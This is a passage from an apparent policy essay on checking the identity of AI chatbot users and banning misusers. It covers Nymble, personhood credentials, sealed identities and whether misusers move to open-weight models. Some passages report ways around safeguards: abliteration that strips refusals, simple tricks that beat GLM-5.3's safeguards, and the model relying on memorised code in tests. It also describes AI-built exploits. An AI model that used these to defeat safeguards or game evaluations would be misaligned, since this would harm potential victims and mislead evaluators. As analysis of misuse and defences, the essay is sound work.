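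Limited checks are much easier to defend than universal ones because most users never have to upload anything. That leaves fewer documents to steal, and the woman asking about her husband can keep using her spare email address.

But limited checks are bad at enforcing bans, because the unchecked accounts that protect everyone else's privacy also let banned users back in.

The conflict is smaller when the check guards a particular capability, such as OpenAI's less restricted hacking models. A researcher banned from those models can't get back in with a new email address, and people who use ChatGPT for recipes are unaffected. This approach doesn't help against fraudsters, who can write scam messages with an ordinary chatbot.

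### Nymble

Tor is a network that hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through several computers. Vandals used it to deface Wikipedia, whose administrators couldn't tell which Tor users were responsible and blocked them all. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011), in *Nymble*, designed a way to block only the vandals without identifying them. They did this by dividing what anyone can know about a user between two organisations:

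1. The user connects directly to a "Pseudonym Manager", which sees their IP address and gives them a pseudonym for the day. It doesn't learn which website they want to visit.
2. The user then goes through Tor to a "Nymble Manager", shows the pseudonym and asks for tickets to Wikipedia. This second organisation learns the pseudonym and the website but not the IP address.
3. Wikipedia accepts one ticket from each user in each time period. If a period lasts five minutes, the user gets 288 tickets a day, and Wikipedia can't tell that they belong to the same person.
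4. If the user vandalises an article, Wikipedia sends that ticket to the Nymble Manager. In return it gets a number, called a seed, that lets it recognise the user's tickets for the rest of the day.

The seed works in only one direction. Each period has its own seed s, which a function f turns into the next one, and a second function g turns each seed into a ticket:

s(t+1) = f(s(t)) and ticket(t) = g(s(t))

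Anyone can compute f, but there is no known practical way to reverse it. Suppose a user vandalises an article at 10:00 and Wikipedia complains at 10:30. Wikipedia can use the seed for 10:30 to work out all later tickets and refuse them until midnight. The seed doesn't reveal earlier tickets, so Wikipedia can't find out what else the user read that morning.

This means a website doesn't have to justify a block. In some older systems, a complaint could expose everything a user had done, so someone had to decide whether the offence was serious enough to justify that. Under Nymble, a wrongly blocked user loses access for the day but stays anonymous. Users can also check the list of blocked tickets before showing their own, and leave without the website recognising them.

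It is also fast. Tsang and colleagues report that a server needs about a millisecond to check each user, while one alternative would take tens of seconds with 1,000 people blocked.

An AI company couldn't adopt Nymble as it stands. Blocks last a day because IP addresses are reassigned, and a longer block might hit whoever gets the address next. A provider may take weeks to notice misuse, and it would want to keep a dangerous user out for years. Someone with access to many IP addresses could also collect many pseudonyms. Tsang and colleagues admit they haven't solved this, and suggest tying pseudonyms to something harder to collect, such as an identity certificate. Users also have to trust the two managers not to combine their records, which would reveal who visits which website.

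### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted organisation, such as a government, give each person at most one digital credential, which would make credentials much harder to collect than IP addresses. The holder could then prove to any website that they are a real person who hasn't signed up there before, without revealing anything else. The authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, were mainly worried about large numbers of fake accounts run by AI, but they also wanted websites to be able to keep banned people out.

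Take Mark, the hypothetical fraudster from Cleveland. His credential could work like this:

1. Mark shows his passport at a government office. The office checks that nobody has used that passport to get a credential before.
2. His phone creates a secret number and a matching public key. The office adds the public key to its list of valid credentials but never sees the secret. It records that it has dealt with this passport, but not which key belongs to it.
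3. When Mark signs up for ChatGPT, his phone combines the secret with OpenAI's name to produce a tag. The same secret and the same name always produce the same tag.
4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case it shows that the tag comes from a secret matching some key on the office's list, but not which key.
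5. OpenAI saves the tag with the account. If it bans Mark, it blocks the tag.

If Mark comes back with a new email address, a new phone number and a VPN, his credential will still produce the same tag, and OpenAI will turn him away. Without the proof in step 4, he could make up a new tag.

One way to calculate tags is to give each provider a public number, raise it to the power of the user's secret, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Here is a toy version that divides by 23, with OpenAI's number set at 2 and Anthropic's at 3:

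| User | Secret | Tag at OpenAI | Tag at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 7 | 2^7 = 128, remainder 13 | 3^7 = 2,187, remainder 2 |
| Mark's flatmate | 4 | 2^4 = 16, remainder 16 | 3^4 = 81, remainder 12 |

OpenAI blocks tag 13, which does not affect the flatmate. Anthropic sees tag 2 and cannot tell that it belongs to the person behind OpenAI's tag 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find Mark's secret by trying every possibility. A real system would use numbers so large that no known method could recover the secret in a reasonable time.

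Adler and colleagues also require that the issuer be unable to trace what people do with their credentials, even if it works with the websites. If hackers stole OpenAI's list of tags, they would get only meaningless numbers. Checking tags would also avoid the false matches that make searching banned users' faces so unreliable, because Mark's tag is either on the list or it isn't.

A wrongly banned user would be blocked only at that provider. They could appeal without giving their name, by proving they hold the credential behind the blocked tag. The provider would still have to read the appeal and admit its mistake.

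### What a blocked tag leaves unsolved

Police can't do much with the number 13, so it would not help the retired teacher who lost $18,000 find Mark. Adler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that someone harmed by an AI agent can sue the person behind it only if that person is identifiable, "which a PHC [personhood credential] alone does not achieve."

In the Tumbler Ridge case, if OpenAI had required a credential for both accounts, a tag could have stopped the second one whatever email address the attacker used. But the tag wouldn't have given OpenAI a name to pass to the police.

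Police could still follow payment details and other account data, as they do now. The same data could help identify the woman asking about her husband, despite the cryptography, since she might mention his name or pay with her own card.

She might not trust the system, either. Penney's results suggest that people react to what they believe about surveillance, and few people can check a zero-knowledge proof. Adler and colleagues warn that users may fear a link to their real identity even if none exists. They also point out that a dishonest website could ask people to upload a government ID, supposedly to renew their credential. EFF's *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025) complains more broadly that nobody has yet worked out how to stop the businesses and offices that check digital ID from abusing their position.

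Mark's ban would last only until he got a new secret, which would give him a new tag. Credentials have to be replaced when people lose their phones, and they have to expire or be renewed, partly so that stolen ones stop working. If each replacement came with a new secret and credentials expired every year, a ban that began at a random moment would last six months on average. The issuer could prevent this by giving Mark the same secret again, but then somebody would have to store a copy, and anyone who had it could calculate his tag at every website. Adler and colleagues discuss this trade-off between privacy and recovery but don't settle on one answer.

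Banned users may also have more than one credential. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving a person one credential, so that no single issuer can lock someone out of the internet. If OpenAI accepted credentials from five issuers, Mark could sign up five times. If each account survived five misuses on average, as in the earlier example, and he made $50 per misuse, he would make 5 × 5 × $50 = $1,250 before he ran out of credentials.

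After that he would have to buy somebody else's credential. The Indonesian recruits who opened Claude accounts for a dollar or two could also sell access to their credentials. Each recruit could supply only one Claude account per issuer, though, so brokers would use up recruits quickly and prices would probably rise. A recruit who didn't want to use Claude herself might not care if Anthropic blocked her tag forever. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, wherever a service doesn't limit how often one credential can be used.

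### Who issues such credentials?

British Columbia was already issuing something similar to personhood credentials when Adler and colleagues wrote about them in 2024, but they don't report any test of whether it kept banned people off a website. They call the benefits of personhood credentials "prospective" and ask governments to pay for pilots.

Worldcoin, now called World, is by far the largest related project that Adler and colleagues mention. It scans people's irises to confirm that they are unique, and it had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Several governments restricted its data collection, and some later lifted the restrictions. Sam Altman co-founded the company behind it, so he could in theory profit from both the AI that makes fake accounts convincing and a product that detects them. Adler and colleagues disclose this connection and say they aren't endorsing World or any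 other system.

A 2024 law required European Union countries to offer their residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. Adler and colleagues list these wallets among related projects, but a wallet that can prove its owner's age to a website doesn't necessarily limit the owner to one account there. OpenAI and Anthropic were still asking for physical documents in 2026.

### Sealed identities

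A government that wanted to ban people without naming them, but still let police identify criminals, could add a sealed identity. When Mark signed up, his phone would encrypt the name from his passport so that only an independent custodian could read it. The phone would send OpenAI the encrypted name along with the tag and a proof that the name matched his passport. If Mark used his account for fraud, police could ask a judge to order the custodian to decrypt that one name.

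This would protect privacy better than handing OpenAI a passport. A hacker who broke into OpenAI would get names they couldn't read, and a curious employee couldn't look anyone up. Investigators would also need to convince a judge, so a subpoena would no longer be enough.

Cryptographers have long proposed similar systems. With a "group signature", anyone in a group can sign a message anonymously, but a manager can reveal who signed it. Tsang and colleagues rejected this approach for Nymble. In one version of group signatures, the manager can release information that exposes everything a person has signed, including messages from before the complaint. Somebody then has to decide when exposing a user is fair, and honest users have to worry about that decision.

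They contrast this with electronic cash, where a system can automatically reveal anyone who spends the same coin twice. That works because spending a coin twice has an exact definition, which fraud and planned violence lack.

Sealed identities would also break Adler and colleagues' rule that nobody can trace a credential's use, even if issuers and websites collude. The system would depend on the custodian's honesty. Anyone who stole the custodian's key could read every sealed name they obtained, and a future government could order the custodian to unmask protesters as well as fraudsters.

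One defence is to split the key among five custodians so that it takes any three of them to reveal a name. If each custodian had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.12%. But the risks wouldn't be independent if all five were in the same country, because one government could pressure them all. Custodians in several countries would be harder to pressure, but police might then wait months for an answer, as they do with treaty requests.

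Sold and stolen credentials are a harder problem. If Mark bought his credential from a student in Jakarta, the judge and the custodians could follow every rule for unsealing a name, and the police would still get the student's name instead of Mark's. Nobody can seal a name again after the police have read it. A judge could reduce such mistakes by first asking for other evidence, such as logins from the suspect's home, but investigators who already had that evidence might not need the sealed name.

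Much also depends on the issuer's honesty. A corrupt issuer could create and sell credentials for people who don't exist, and a court that opened one of these credentials would find a name that belongs to no real person.

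## Do misusers move to open-weight models and services that do not check?

Suppose OpenAI bans Mark, the hypothetical fraudster from Cleveland, and recognises him every time he tries to return. He can still write his scam messages with a chatbot from a company that doesn't ask for ID, or with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. Criminologists call this displacement. How much it undermines ID checks depends on how many misusers move and how much worse the alternatives are for their purposes.

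### Models without a provider

If Mark runs a model on his own computer, his prompts never leave it, so no company can flag his chats, close his account or answer a subpoena about him. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that monitoring, filters and user bans all depend on controlling access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently.

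A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people with the weights can often undo this training. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes how Anthropic's researchers used a technique called "abliteration" to weaken the refusals of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026. The model could still do most of its normal tasks.

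The best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Even Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 320 GB of memory, while a high-end gaming graphics card has around 32 GB. Most people who want to use it will have to rent a powerful computer or pay a company that already runs it.

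| How Mark uses the model | Who can cut him off | Where his prompts may be |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded to his own computer | Nobody | On his computer |
| Downloaded to a rented computer | The cloud company | On the rented computer, which the cloud company may not inspect |
| Through a company that hosts an open-weight model | The host | In the host's logs, if it keeps any |
| Through the developer of a closed model | The developer | In the developer's logs, if it keeps any |

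A company that hosts an open-weight model can check IDs, scan chats and ban customers just as OpenAI can. But it can't stop a banned customer from using the model elsewhere, because other hosts can offer the same one.

Police can still find people who use open-weight models. Cloud companies and hosts have payment and login records. Some programs save chats on the user's laptop, which police can seize, much as Tokyo police found Hayashi's ransomware on his computer. The retired teacher's $18,000 went to an account that Mark controls, whichever model wrote the message.

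The chance of an early warning disappears when misusers move to open-weight models or services that do not check. OpenAI could flag the Tumbler Ridge attacker and report the Brazilian farmer only because it could see their chats.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index of general ability and measured the time since the best model of any kind had last been not significantly better.

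This test is fairly generous. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but a gap that small could be noise. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag grew to six months.

Epoch thinks even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed labs also don't release some of their best models, but this matters less here because misusers can't use those either.

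AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was closer to the frontier on the short tasks than on the long attack. AISI considers the attack results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

Two other estimates use different indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), the most recent estimate, uses Epoch's hacking index.

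| What the estimate covers | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | Best available each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General ability (yaroslavvb, June 2026) | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI, July 2026) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Hacking index (Barry, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

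A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July, British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest closed models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 cases. Kimi K3, which was about to become an open-weight model, never did. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

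GLM-5.3 came out a month later and did better. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on the same set of flaws, compared with 56 (14%) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If the two tests are comparable, GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with a model from the spring but not with the best available, since the strongest models in the government test succeeded about half the time.

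These tests can also overstate the models' abilities. AISI's simulated network has nobody defending it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code may spot the change without being good at finding flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular had also seen this in closed models.

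### Which misuse needs the best model?

Mark doesn't need a frontier model to write 300 versions of a fake text message from a bank. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. If that still holds, Mark's gaming computer can run a model about as capable as the leading chatbots of late 2025, which could write a convincing text message. Switching would take him an afternoon of installing software.

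Misusers have more reason to avoid open-weight models when an intrusion is difficult, at least for a while. The GTG-1002 spies used Claude in 2025 even though they could have downloaded a Chinese model for free. They presumably thought Claude was worth the risk of being caught. AISI measured open-weight models as six to ten months behind on hacking at the time.

A group like GTG-1002 might now choose an open-weight model instead. In AISI's simulated attack, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly after disclosing GTG-1002's campaign. An open-weight model may therefore be about as good at hacking today as the model the group used then.

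*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives a more practical example. Mozilla publishes fixes for security flaws in its Firefox browser before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes to attacks that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as a web page loaded. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. These were controlled experiments, and a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page before they updated Firefox.

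Attackers can also make up for an open-weight model's weaker skills by making more attempts. According to AISI, one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Repeated attempts work well for finding a flaw in software on the attacker's own machine, but in a real company's network the first few failures might alert the defenders.

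ID checks on the best hacking models therefore give defenders time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, defenders have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can use equally capable models without showing ID. A browser maker can fix a lot in that time, but a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff may not be able to.

### Have misusers actually moved?

There is very little direct evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic can see that a banned customer hasn't come back, but not whether the customer gave up or switched to another chatbot. Neither appears to have published an estimate of how many switch. No study of criminal forums seems to have followed misusers from one service to another after a ban or an ID check.

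People who say they will leave are easier to find. They include the Claude users who objected to ID checks and Mike, the Californian whom OpenAI locked out. But there's no sign that these people were misusing AI, and customers who threaten to cancel don't always do it.

Criminals use open-weight models. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on hacking forums in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. This doesn't show that criminals switched from other services, because WormGPT's customers may never have had a ChatGPT account.

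Other misusers have made an effort to keep using closed models. The Storm-2139 group allegedly stole keys to make images through Microsoft's cloud, although free image generators had been available to download since 2022. Chinese customers buy Claude through resellers even though several of the best open-weight models come from China. Most of those customers probably aren't criminals, but a fraudster may also find Claude better or more convenient.

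Researchers who track a phishing gang could learn more by checking whether its messages keep arriving after a provider closes its accounts. If the messages continue, the gang either has another account or has switched to another model. If the police ever seized the gang's laptops, they could find out which.

### What studies of street crime found

Criminologists have much better data on the displacement of offline crime. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder to commit in a particular setting, such as better locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to a nearby street or a different kind of target.

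Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations. In another 27%, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure didn't cover. For thirteen of the studies, they could compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime prevented. When crime moved, usually less moved than was prevented, so the measures were still worthwhile.

The 26% is a share of observations, not of crimes, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the crime moved. The studies could also have missed offenders who went somewhere the researchers didn't look.

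Displacement may be more complete online, because Mark can paste the same prompt into a different website, while a burglar who finds new locks on one estate has to travel to another and learn when its residents are out. But if scammers hear that OpenAI takes passports and calls the police, some may assume that every chatbot company does, and stop. This would resemble the falls in crime that Guerette and Bowers found beyond the protected area.

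### An invented example

Suppose that 100 people misuse a chatbot and each does one unit of harm a month. The provider starts checking everyone's ID. Forty of them stop, 30 move to a model that is half as useful to them, and 30 evade the check and carry on as before. The harm that remains is

40 × 0 + 30 × 0.5 + 30 × 1 = 45

Harm falls by 55%, although 60 of the 100 people still misuse AI. If the other model is just as useful to the people who move, as it might be for writing scam messages, harm falls by only 40%.

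But some misusers do more harm than others. Suppose ten of the 100 are skilled hackers who each do ten units of harm, while the other 90 do one unit each, for a total of 190. Suppose also that the same numbers of people stop, move and evade the check as before.

| What the ten hackers do | Harm before | Harm after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, and find the new model half as useful | 190 | 90 | 53% |
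| Move, and find it 90% as useful | 190 | 130 | 32% |
| Evade the check | 190 | 135 | 29% |

If hackers who move to open-weight models or services that do not check identity lose half of the help they got from AI, it hardly matters that the most dangerous people are the ones who move. The result is much worse if they lose only a tenth. That is a real possibility, because skilled hackers are better at removing a model's refusals and doing the work it can't.

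The provider also can no longer monitor the people who leave. If it detects half of the misusers on its service, it would have caught 50 of the original 100 but now catches only 15 of the 30 evaders. Perhaps nobody is monitoring the 30 who moved. Harm falls by 55%, but the number of people detected falls by 70%. That could be a bad trade if one of those who moved is planning a shooting.

### One company's checks or a rule for everyone

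If only one company checks IDs, it may lose honest customers as well as misusers to its competitors. This gives every company a reason to check as few people as possible. Applying the same rule to all hosted services, including companies that host open-weight models, would remove that disadvantage. It would also stop misusers from avoiding checks by switching websites.

In the equal-harm example, the people who moved account for 15 of the remaining 45 units of harm. A common rule that stopped all of them would raise the reduction in harm from 55% to 70%, while stopping everyone who evades the check would raise it to 85%. A regulator working with these numbers should probably make the existing checks harder to fool before extending them to every small host. In practice, a common rule would gain less than those 15 percentage points, because some of the people who moved would buy a verified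 account or download a model.

The United States has nothing close to a common rule. OpenAI and Anthropic give access to their strongest hacking models only to organisations that have registered. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't appear to cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple tricks got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They did the tests for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Irregular also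 found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 hacking scenarios.

Services abroad would be the hardest to include, because an American rule wouldn't bind a host in a country that doesn't require checks. Even where a foreign host does identify its customers, as Chinese law requires, a detective in Ohio may be unable to get a customer's name. The government could press card companies to stop processing payments to hosts that don't check, or order internet providers to block them. Determined misusers would switch to cryptocurrency and a VPN, but some others might give up.

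Another option is to check the people who rent computers. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI system needs computing power to run, wherever its weights came from. But the checks on cloud customers that Egan and Heim propose are designed for people who train the most advanced models, which takes far more computing power than running one. A single rented server with eight 80 GB graphics cards has enough memory for GLM-5.3 Flash. A threshold low enough to cover someone renting such a server would also cover many universities and small businesses.

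Governments could also restrict the release of weights, but that wouldn't affect the copies people already have. It would also hurt some of the people whom ID checks put at risk. The woman asking about her abusive husband, for example, could use an open-weight model on her own laptop without any company seeing her questions, as long as her husband doesn't have access to the laptop.

Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face, which distributes them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than organisations like hospitals can.

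A common rule makes most sense for abilities that no downloadable model has yet, such as the most advanced hacking. It could cover a small number of customers at a few companies, and lapse once an open-weight model catches up. For scam messages, open-weight models caught up long ago. Requiring every chatbot user to show a passport would still stop fraudsters who are unwilling to install a model themselves, but Mark could set one up in an afternoon.
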